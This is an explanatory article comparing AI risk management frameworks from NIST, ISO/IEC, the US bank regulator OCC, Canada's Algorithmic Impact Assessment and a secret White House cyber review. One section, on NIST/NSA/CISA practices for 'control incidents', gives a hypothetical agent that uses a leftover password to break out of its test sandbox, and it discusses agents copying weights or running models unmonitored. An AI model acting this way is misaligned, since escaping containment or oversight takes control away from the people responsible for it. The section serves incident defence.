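# AI risk assessment frameworks from governments, standards bodies and companies

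## What an AI risk assessment framework is, and who writes them

An AI risk assessment framework is a document that sets out how an organisation should find, judge and treat the risks of an AI system. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies all write them. The best-known government example is the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023. The most commonly cited standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation runs its AI-related processes. Developers of the most capable models publish their own policies, generally called frontier safety frameworks. These documents differ considerably in length, purpose and force, but most borrow from a general method of risk management that makers of aircraft and medical devices used long before anyone applied it to AI.

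### Risk, and the steps for dealing with it

In safety work, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's framework, similarly defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a 1% chance of losing £1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing £10 million both come to £10. NIST's definition does not require multiplication, and it is useful to keep the two numbers separate because a small firm can absorb a £1,000 loss but would probably not survive losing £10 million.

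*Risk management* (2018), a general standard better known as ISO 31000, defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a federation of national standards bodies. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, uses a narrower definition based on the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives Guide 51 priority for the most capable AI systems, because the main aim there is to protect people. The choice of definition affects where an analyst starts. If a hospital's AI system misses some tumours, an analyst using Guide 51 starts from the injured patient, while one using ISO 31000 starts from the hospital's objectives and considers the patient to the extent that patient safety is one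 of them.

ISO 31000 also provides the sequence of steps that most frameworks share: identify, analyse, evaluate, treat and monitor risks. As an invented example, suppose a café sells nut-free cake from a kitchen that also handles almonds.

Before the first step, the owner needs risk criteria, which an organisation uses to judge whether a risk is significant or acceptable. The owner decides that the café may cause a serious allergic reaction at most once in fifty years. This limit is the café's risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept.

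To identify the risk, the owner looks for its source (almond flour and shared knives), the event that could follow (traces of nut in a nut-free slice), the consequence (an allergic reaction) and any control already in place (staff wipe the knives). In the analysis step, the owner estimates the size of the risk. If one slice in 2,000 picks up traces, one buyer in 100 has a serious nut allergy, and the café sells 40,000 of these slices a year, the expected number of reactions is 40,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/100 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. In the evaluation step, the owner compares this rate with the criterion and finds that it is ten times too high.

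The owner therefore has to treat the risk. Banning almonds from the kitchen would remove the source. A second set of knives and boards would make contamination less likely, and an adrenaline injector behind the counter would make a reaction less severe. The owner buys the second set, contamination falls to one slice in 40,000, and the expected rate drops to one reaction in a hundred years. The owner compares this residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, with the criterion again before putting the cake back on sale. The owner then monitors the risk by swabbing the boards every month, logging complaints and repeating the assessment when the recipe changes. ISO cautions in its definitions that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

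Risk assessment is the part of risk management that covers identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. Risk management also includes treatment, monitoring and reporting. Most "risk assessment frameworks" for AI, including NIST's, cover all of risk management. The word "evaluation" often causes confusion because AI developers use it for a test of what a model can do, whereas in the standards "risk evaluation" means comparing a result with the risk criteria. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares five company frameworks with international standards, places model evaluations under risk analysis.

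Other frameworks follow the same sequence but name the steps differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups methods for managing the risks of general-purpose AI into identification, analysis and evaluation, mitigation, and governance. NIST divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and has matched them clause by clause to ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI. In the Map function, for example, an organisation establishes the context and identifies the related risks.

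The arithmetic is harder to apply to AI systems than to the café, where the owner could count slices. NIST notes a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and warns that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. ISO 31000 allows for this by accepting estimates of likelihood that are subjective or purely verbal. Criteria for acceptable risk also vary. Civil aviation has a numerical criterion of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues convert to about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. They found that the thresholds in company AI frameworks were mostly verbal descriptions of scenarios to avoid. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance, and leaves each organisation to set a reasonable one where no law or sector rule already does.

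### What a framework is not

AI risk assessment frameworks are easy to confuse with principles, laws and technical tests. A principle states an aim, such as "AI systems should be safe and fair", but gives no procedure for reaching it. A law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce. Most frameworks are voluntary, although a law can refer to one or require a company to have one. A technical test measures something, such as how often a model gives correct instructions for a dangerous task, but someone still has to decide whether the result is acceptable.

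The last related type of document is the list of controls, a control being any measure that maintains or changes a risk. *AI Risk Mitigations*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, lists more than 2,200 measures extracted from 47 frameworks and classifies them by who should act, at what stage and against which risk. A company could adopt a hundred of these measures and still not know whether it had treated its largest risk. A framework is supposed to give the company a procedure for finding out. Narayanan and Schoeberl (2023), in *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, use the term "process frameworks" for documents that provide such a procedure and treat them as one type of tool among several.

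In practice, AI risk assessment frameworks overlap with other kinds of document. Many open with principles, and some include tests or an annex of controls. A practical way to identify a framework is to check whether it explains how to get from a possible harm to a decision about that harm.

### Three kinds of author

People most often sort frameworks by who wrote them. Government guidance is usually voluntary. NIST took 18 months to write its framework and drew on more than 240 organisations, according to the web edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework has to be general because it is meant for so many users.

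Committees of national standards bodies write standards by consensus. ISO 31000 covers any risk to any organisation, ISO 14971 covers medical devices, and IEC 31010 helps users choose among assessment techniques. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which concerns how an organisation runs its processes. An auditor can certify that an organisation meets this standard. Accreditation is another body's approval of the auditor. Many standards offer no certification. ISO says that ISO 31000, for example, provides guidelines and cannot be used for certification.

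Company frameworks are narrower and more concrete. A frontier safety framework is a policy that a developer of the most capable models writes and must itself follow. It sets out how the developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models. These policies usually centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that, once reached, call for specified safeguards or further analysis.

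| | Government guidance | Standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual reader** | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Managers and auditors in any sector | The developer's own staff and leadership; outside observers |
| **Level of detail** | Outcomes to achieve, seldom with numbers | Processes and records, for any type of risk or system | Named catastrophic risks, thresholds and safeguards |
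| **Checker** | Usually none; examiners in some regulated sectors | Certification auditors for some standards, none for others | Mainly the company's own officers and board; outside experts at some companies |
| **Pace of revision** | From yearly to about four years | Review about every five years at ISO | Whenever the company decides |

The last row matters more for AI than for most technologies. ISO published ISO 31000 in 2018, confirmed it unchanged in 2023 and now has a third edition at the committee-draft stage. NIST (2026) released the draft of its framework's second version on 9 December 2026, nearly four years after the first. The draft is titled *Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, after the US government's new official term for AI. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the same four functions and 72 subcategories. Slow revision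 lets users build procedures around a stable text. It also means that ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, both from 2023, largely reflect AI systems built for a single task.

Some frameworks don't fit the table well. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) could go in either of the first two columns, because China's National Technical Committee 260, a standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of a government office, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A new version has appeared every year since 2024. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, is clearly a government body, but it wrote its framework (OCC, 2026) for bank examiners, so a bank that reads it knows they will inspect its use of AI.

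### Sorting by level instead of by author

In early 2025, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, sorted the field differently in a crosswalk, a document that matches the parts of one framework to the parts of another. West, Hubbard and Friedman grouped ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and Singapore's AI Verify, a government-backed framework for testing AI systems, as "micro-level operational frameworks". They classed as "macro-level governance frameworks" White House executive orders, the Secure by Design principles for software makers, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 summit on AI safety. They compared all of these under NIST's four functions and concluded that the two levels complement each other.

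This sorting helps people who have to manage AI risk because it separates documents that a team can use to plan its work, such as NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, from summit declarations, which it can't use that way. Sorting by author would group the Bletchley Declaration with NIST's framework because both come from governments. It would also hide how much the operational documents overlap. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* include official mappings between its framework and both AI Verify and ISO/IEC 23894, so a company that has done the work for one of them can reuse much of it for another.

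Sorting the frameworks by level hides who checks whether they are followed. The crosswalk places ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework side by side, but a customer can ask a supplier for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, while a supplier that says it follows NIST's framework is reporting on itself. The crosswalk also leaves out company frameworks, which are operational in their detail but cover only a few extreme risks at a few firms. Comparing the documents by NIST's functions probably makes them look more alike than they are, because anything outside those functions has no obvious place in the comparison.

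Sorting documents by level is the better guide for choosing which one to work from, but sorting by authorship says more about how far to trust a claim of compliance, because it shows who can change the text, who can inspect the result and who gains from a favourable one. For example, a company that writes its own thresholds can also loosen them, and sorting only by level would give a reader no reason to check for that.

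### Two readers

People in different roles in an organisation need different things from these documents. An engineer deciding what to test and build needs to know which harm to look for, which test is relevant to it, what result should stop a release and which safeguard to try next. An instruction such as "measure the system's safety" is of little help with those decisions.

The result of a risk assessment also depends on whether the assessor works for the developer, which builds an AI model or system, or the deployer, which puts it to use. NIST points out that the two can see different risks in the same model because the developer often does not know how customers will use it, and the deployer may not know how the developer measured its risks. An engineer at a hospital that buys a diagnostic model may therefore have to test it again on the hospital's own patients.

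Board members must decide how much risk to accept and then oversee the people who manage it. As Ziosi and colleagues explain in their 2025 comparison, ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and oversight bodies accountable for overseeing how management does so. Board members seldom need the details of a test, but they do need to know how large the residual risk is, how sure the staff are of that estimate, who would bear the harm, and whether anyone outside the project has checked.

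An engineer might report that a model completed 62% of a set of hacking exercises, but a board cannot decide from that figure alone whether to accept the risk. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide meant to help organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks and divide resources among them. To express the hacking result in those terms, someone must first estimate who might use the model for an attack, how much it would help them and what damage would follow.

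## Government guidance

NIST's AI framework is largely general, but governments have also written much narrower documents. One is for US bank examiners, another is for companies whose AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal) exceed their instructions during tests, and a third is a Canadian questionnaire that produces a numerical score. The number of systems a document covers doesn't determine how precisely it sets the limit of acceptable risk, and even a very narrow document can leave that limit entirely to its reader.

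### The structure of NIST's framework

NIST's four functions divide into 19 categories, which divide into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short statement of an outcome, written as though the organisation had already achieved it. Users check whether each statement is true of their organisation and, where it isn't, decide whether to make it true.

| Function | Categories | Subcategories | Main subjects |
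|---|---|---|---|
| **Govern** | 6 | 19 | Policies, accountability, staff and culture, outside suppliers |
| **Map** | 5 | 18 | Context, intended use, expected benefits and costs, people affected |
| **Measure** | 4 | 22 | Test methods, trustworthiness, tracking risks over time |
| **Manage** | 4 | 13 | Priorities, treatment of risks, response and recovery |

Govern concerns the whole organisation, while the other functions mostly concern a particular system. NIST expects most users to start with Map once the Govern outcomes are in place, but it sets no fixed order. Under Govern, a hospital that wants to buy a diagnostic model would name the people accountable for it. Under Map, it would record which patients the model will be used for and that radiologists will use it as a second reader. Under Measure, it would test the model's errors. Under Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead and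 how to switch the model off if it performs badly.

More than half of the Measure subcategories belong to one category, which covers trustworthiness. NIST considers an AI system trustworthy to the extent that it is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. NIST acknowledges that these characteristics can conflict. For example, some privacy techniques reduce a model's accuracy when data are sparse. The framework has no rule for resolving these conflicts, so the hospital would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for its patients' privacy.

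### Two subcategories and what they leave open

Map 1.5 is probably the most important subcategory for risk assessment. It reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." To meet it, the hospital has to write down how much risk it will accept. A useful answer might be that the model may miss at most two cancers in every 10,000 scans. NIST does not specify the number, the unit or how senior the person who chooses them should be. A hospital that wrote "we have a low tolerance for patient harm" could reasonably argue that it had also met the subcategory.

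Measure 2.6 is more demanding. It requires the organisation to evaluate the system regularly for the safety risks it found under Map, and to demonstrate before deployment that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". That tolerance comes from Map 1.5, so the test can be no more precise than what the organisation wrote there. Suppose the hospital runs the model on 10,000 past scans and it misses five cancers. The model fails if the tolerance is two missed cancers and passes if it is ten. If the hospital has written only that its tolerance is low, nobody can tell whether the model passes.

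Measure 2.6 does not specify a sample size or a level of confidence, so the hospital also has to decide how much evidence is enough. If it tests the model on 5,000 scans and the model misses one cancer, the observed rate is two misses per 10,000 scans, exactly at the limit. But the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.05 to about 11 misses per 10,000, so the true rate could be far below the limit or more than five times as high.

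NIST has good reason to leave these choices open, since no single risk tolerance would suit both a cancer detector and a film recommender. The disadvantage is mainly to outsiders. Two hospitals can both follow the framework faithfully while one accepts five times as many missed cancers as the other, and a patient who knows only that both follow it can't tell which hospital accepts more.

### The Playbook and the profiles

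NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework, has an entry for every subcategory. Each entry explains the outcome, suggests actions, lists what to document and points to further reading. One suggestion for Map 1.5 is to identify the level of risk above which the organisation will not deploy a system. A hospital that followed this advice would find it harder to state only that it has "low tolerance", but it would still have to choose the level itself. NIST says users can pick from the suggestions and advises against treating the Playbook as a checklist.

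Profiles adapt the framework to a particular setting. NIST describes use-case profiles as implementations of its functions, categories and subcategories based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The most developed profile, from July 2024, is for generative AI systems, which produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including confabulation (confidently stated false output), breaches of data privacy, and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It lists just over 200 actions, each with a code linking it to a subcategory and labels linking it to one or more of the risks.

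An engineer can plan work around these actions more easily than around an outcome such as "the system is safe". Under Measure 2.6, the profile includes checking training data for information about such weapons, for private data and for violent material. Another action, under Govern, is to set minimum thresholds for performance and review them when deciding whether to deploy. The developer still has to choose those thresholds, because the profile specifies what to assess but not what result is acceptable. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a later draft, goes into more technical detail on measuring how much AI helps people perform harmful tasks.

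In April 2026 NIST also published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. The note outlines what the profile might cover but doesn't give operators guidance they can apply.

### Draft version 2.0

The draft second version changes much less than its new title suggests. gHale reports that it is backward-compatible, so organisations already using the first version will not need to change their activities significantly. A company that has mapped its procedures to Measure 2.6 can probably keep that mapping, but it should check the wording, because NIST could rewrite the subcategories without changing their number.

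NIST's draft adds a focus on generative AI and agents, matches the functions more closely to the stages of an AI system's life, and clarifies an organisation's roles and activities in managing risk. Clearer roles should help most with agents. When a deployer connects a developer's model to a payment system, the developer controls how the model behaves and the deployer controls what it can access, so either could assume that the other has assessed the risk of a mistaken payment.

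NIST also puts more emphasis on risk management as a way to get the benefits of AI. According to gHale, the revision responds to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan and to more than three years of user feedback. In that plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. This matters for users because the 2023 version has a Govern category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The 60-day comment period on the draft closes on 8 February 2027. Until NIST issues a final text, the 2023 version remains the safer basis for new procedures.

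The new title follows an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The change could mislead readers, because AI developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, whereas NIST's framework covers ordinary systems. The OCC, the bank regulator, defines the new term as the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

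### Guidance for bank examiners

The OCC's examiner framework of November 2026 covers only banking and is written for bank examiners. It has sixteen components, including permitted use, human oversight, data governance, outside vendors, cybersecurity, testing and internal audit. For each one, the OCC describes how AI might affect a bank's existing controls and suggests what an examiner could consider. The framework mainly concerns generative AI and agents because the OCC has separate guidance on managing the risks of other models.

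The OCC's most useful suggestion is to sort AI systems into risk tiers by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication does not determine the tier. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that issues refunds by itself would rank as riskier than a chatbot whose replies an employee checks, even if the chatbot runs on a much more capable model.

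This makes the tiers practical for engineers, who can lower a system's risk by redesigning its role. If the bank required an employee to approve any payment above $50 by the refund agent, it would reduce both the potential loss and the agency it transfers, without changing the model. The tiers also draw attention to simple systems that a ranking by technical power would miss.

The OCC, though, leaves banks almost as free as NIST does to decide how much risk is acceptable. It calls its tiering method illustrative and mostly describes what banks "could" or "may" do. It says banks should count AI's contribution to existing risks, such as credit and operational risk, under their ordinary risk management frameworks. It also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and does not require banks to define a separate appetite for AI risk.

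This approach is reasonable because banks already have limits for many of these risks, and a loan that goes bad costs the same whether a person or a model approved it. The board also gets figures it understands and does not have to invent a tolerance for AI in general. The drawback is that a single fault can affect several categories of risk. If a bank uses one vendor's model for lending, fraud detection and customer service, and an update makes it worse at all three, each department may record a modest problem while nobody adds up the total. The OCC notes that its framework may help trace such links, but it does not require banks to aggregate their AI risk.

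Examiners will be using the framework, so it has more practical force than this tentative language suggests. The OCC intends to update it regularly. It discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

### Ten practices for AI control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is narrower still. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It was published in October, following a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. The workshop report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists further work, including new resources for model developers and an update of NIST's general guidelines on responding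 to cybersecurity incidents.

The agencies first had to define a new type of event, the control incident. It occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or keep it under human oversight. For example, it would be a control incident if a company gave an agent a programming exercise in an isolated test environment, and the agent found a password that an engineer had left behind and used it to enter an outside server. If an attacker had hidden instructions on a web page telling the agent to do this, the agencies would count the action as instructed and would not treat it as the main cause of a control incident. If an engineer had spotted the password and cancelled it just before the agent tried it, the company would have had a near-miss.

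Standard definitions of a cybersecurity incident don't quite cover control incidents, because they concern the system or information under attack, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised movement of physical machinery as examples.

The ten practices follow the order in which a company would need them. The company first builds technical controls and prepares its staff. It then monitors for unexpected activity, and tests and secures the monitors themselves. When it detects an incident, it collects and analyses evidence and shuts the activity down. Before letting the agents resume work, it verifies and strengthens their containment. The last three practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information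 publicly.

The technical controls are detailed enough for an engineer to use directly. They include giving agents only the access they need, running them on infrastructure that is discarded after a single use, limiting communication between agents, and restricting network access to a list of approved destinations where possible. The agencies advise companies to pay particular attention to ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run a model without monitoring. They also recommend designing security to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. This assumption is much stronger than most office software requires, and it gives engineers a clear reason to fix even a minor misconfiguration before a test.

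The document is less definite about how serious an incident must be to require a particular response, and it does not say how many near-misses are too many. The agencies want each organisation to establish its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. Two companies could therefore follow all ten practices and still disagree about whether the same event requires a day's investigation or a halt to training.

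### A questionnaire that produces a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how federal departments are run, publishes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that computes a result from a department's answers. Departments generally have to complete it when they plan to use an automated system, such as one that sorts visa applications, to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. They fill it in early in the design, update it before the system goes into use, and publish the results.

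The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, its impact and the data. They include whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable and whether the algorithm will be difficult to explain. Each answer carries points. For example, describing the effects of a decision as "reversible" adds one point, and describing them as "irreversible" adds four. The mitigation questions cover consultation and safeguards, including whether the department has a documented process for testing its data for bias.

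The tool adds up the risk points to get a raw impact score and the mitigation points to get a mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the tool reduces the raw score by 15%. Otherwise the raw score stands. With R for the raw score and M for the mitigation score, each as a percentage of its maximum, the final score is:

- R, if M is below 80%
- 0.85 × R, if M is 80% or more

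The final score determines one of four impact levels.

| Impact level | Final score | Typical effect of a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief |
| **II** | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term |
| **III** | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| **IV** | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual |

Suppose the visa system has a raw score of 58%. If the department's mitigation score is 82%, the final score is 0.85 × 58% = 49.3%, and the system falls into Level II. If the mitigation score is 79%, the final score stays at 58% and the system falls into Level III. A few points for paperwork and consultation could determine whether a human must make the final decision on an application, because Canada's rules require this at Levels III and IV but allow a Level II system to decide without direct human involvement.

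The formula also limits the effect of safeguards, since a 15% reduction can move a system down by one level at most. A system with a raw score of 90% stays in Level IV whatever the department does, because 0.85 × 90% is 76.5%. This seems sensible, because a department can't turn a system that makes irreversible decisions about vulnerable people into a low-impact one by answering the mitigation questions well.

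The score is a reasonable guide to how much scrutiny a system needs, but it is less precise than it looks. It does not measure the probability of harm or the expected number of injured people. Its weights reflect the judgement of the people who wrote the questionnaire, and the department answers the questions about its own system. More importantly, the tool concentrates on the kind of decision and the procedures around it, and gives little weight to measured performance. Two visa systems could get the same score even if one wrongly refused 1% of eligible applicants and the other 10%, so a department still has to test its system to find out whether it works.

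### How far the claim of generality holds

Some government guidance is narrow in scope. The OCC's guidance is for one profession, the ten practices concern a type of event that few organisations can yet have, and Canada's questionnaire applies to administrative decisions by one government. All three give their readers more specific actions to take than NIST's framework does.

Published government guidance seldom fixes the maximum acceptable risk. Canada comes closest by setting obligations for each level of impact, but even a Level IV system can go ahead with the Treasury Board's approval. Governments are probably not inherently reluctant to set limits, since civil aviation has a numerical limit on catastrophic failures. But aviation authorities deal with a fairly uniform product and a harm that everyone can recognise. An agency writing about AI in general has neither, and even the OCC, which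 covers only banking, has to allow for banks of very different size and complexity. Governments might be able to set firmer limits if they focused on a single capability and a single type of harm.

### The unpublished White House framework

The White House has tried a similar approach for AI models with advanced hacking abilities, but the threshold it uses is not public. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how the process works. National security officials build the tests and set a threshold, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that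 get to use it before the public does.

Officials finished the framework for this voluntary review by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had by then reviewed a draft, that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but not public. A few days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out cheaper open models. If that is right, a capable open model might avoid a test that a similarly capable closed model would face.

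Protect Democracy, a US advocacy group, sued for the text on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to release it. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The lawsuit then produced 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they were almost entirely blacked out.

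The framework had still not appeared by early November. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had identified, despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter, describes the records in the most detail. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are notices to AI companies, mostly emails, of which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access. The earliest of these dates from 25 June, so officials were apparently clearing partners about five weeks before the framework was complete.

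The government withheld the seven-page text partly under the national security exemption, which applies to classified information. This appears to conflict with the earlier report that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the earlier report may have been wrong.

Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how voluntary the review is. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get access. Protect Democracy is the plaintiff, and nobody outside the process can check its account against the text. A developer might be free to decline without consequences, or might reasonably fear losing government goodwill. Publishing the text might not settle this, but it would show what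 the government asks for and whether a company can challenge a decision.

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them, and detailed results could show attackers what a model is good for. These reasons don't obviously extend to the rules on who decides, how long a review takes or how a firm becomes a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and determines which models meet it, and that nobody outside checks for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already work with the security agencies and take no money from the developers. Independent checks would add time and cost, but they would give outsiders some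 reason to trust a threshold they aren't allowed to see.

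## Cross-industry standards and certification

Customers can't inspect a classified threshold, but anyone can buy the text of an international standard, and independent auditors can check companies against some of these standards. The main international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate under it is fairly good evidence that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

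### How an international standard is made

SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes the two organizations' AI standards. National standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, send experts to draft the text, and each country has one vote. A proposal becomes a working draft, then a committee draft, then an enquiry draft that all the national bodies can comment and vote on. If the enquiry leads to technical changes, a final vote follows. The process usually takes about three years.

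ISO's rules describe consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. Unanimity isn't necessary, but a minority can stop a draft. At the enquiry stage, at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, a result of 22 to 8 fails because more than a quarter of the votes are negative, even though 73% are in favour. The committee would have to revise the text until at least one objector changed its vote.

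This procedure gives a standard much of its authority. The text was adopted after objections from countries with different laws and industries, so a supplier can show the same certificate to customers in Japan and Canada. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must also base technical regulations on suitable international standards where they exist.

Standards that need international agreement take longer to write and are probably less precise. Thirty countries can agree that a company must set a limit on risk much more easily than they can agree on what the limit should be. ISO/IEC 42001 is due for its five-year review in 2028, when national bodies will vote to confirm, revise or withdraw it.

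### ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The clauses with the main requirements fill only twelve of its 51 pages. They have the same numbers and titles as the clauses in other management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that already follows such a standard can extend its existing procedures. The company that makes the hospital's diagnostic model could work through the clauses as follows.

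Under Clause 4, which covers context, the company identifies who has a stake in its AI systems, including patients, hospitals and regulators, and works out what they require. It then sets the scope of its management system, which might include the diagnostic model and leave out a chatbot that answers billing questions. Under Clause 5, top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.

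Clause 6 of the standard, on planning, covers risk assessment. In *ISO/IEC 42001*, the consultant Saxton (2026) summarises the main steps: the company sets AI risk criteria, assesses and treats its risks, justifies the controls it has chosen, and has a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems. The standard defines risk as broadly as ISO 31000 does, so the term covers a lost contract as well as a missed tumour. The impact assessment compensates for this breadth by focusing on the consequences for individuals, groups and society.

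Clause 7 covers money, skills, communication and documents. Clause 8 repeats three headings from Clause 6 (risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment) because planning these activities and carrying them out are separate requirements. A company with a good written procedure but no completed assessments would fail Clause 8. Clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audit and management review, and Clause 10 covers correcting any problems found.

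The standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", according to its introduction. A company can therefore take its risk assessment method from ISO/IEC 23894, NIST or its own experience. This makes the standard easy to adopt in very different industries, but it also means that two certified companies may have analysed the same risk in quite different ways.

### The controls and the statement of applicability

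Annex A contains 38 reference controls in nine groups, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The groups cover AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for users and other parties, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control gives staff a way to report concerns about the company's role in an AI system. Annex B, which explains how to implement the controls, takes up about half of the document.

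The company doesn't have to use all 38 controls. It first decides how to treat each risk, then compares its chosen controls with Annex A to check that it hasn't overlooked any it needs. It can also add its own. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and gives the reasons for including or excluding them. The maker of the diagnostic model might include a control on data quality because few of its training scans came from older machines, and exclude a control on suppliers if it buys no data, models or AI services. The Cloud Security Alliance finds that most of the controls apply to most organisations in practice, and that auditors use the statement as their main guide to what a company has in place.

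The reasons are the most useful part of the statement because a customer can dispute them. If the company excluded the supplier control and the hospital knew that the company had bought its training scans from a broker, the hospital could ask why. A customer learns less from the list of controls, since two companies could both include a control on testing even if one tests its model on 200 scans and the other on 200,000. The company also has no duty to publish the statement, so a customer may have to request it.

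### Internal audit and management review

The company audits itself at planned intervals. The internal auditor might pick the last four updates to the diagnostic model and check whether each went through the risk assessment that the company's procedure requires. The auditor has to be independent of the work under audit, and the company can hire an outsider. Top management then reviews the audit results, monitoring data and unresolved problems, and decides what to change.

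ISO and IEC define "top management" as the people who direct the organisation at the highest level, but if the management system covers only part of the organisation, the term refers to the people who run that part. If the system covers only a diagnostics division, for example, the head of that division could carry out the whole management review, and the parent company's board might never see it.

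### The related standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to confuse with three other standards from the same subcommittee.

| Standard | Published | Purpose | Can a company get certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | 2023 | Requirements for managing AI across an organisation | Yes |
| **ISO/IEC 23894** | 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks | No |
| **ISO/IEC 42005** | 2025 | Guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society | No |
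| **ISO/IEC 42006** | 2025 | Rules for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | No; accreditation bodies use it to judge the certifiers |

ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an auditor can fail a company only on a requirement. ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005 consist of recommendations, so if a supplier advertises a certificate under either one, the standard does not support it.

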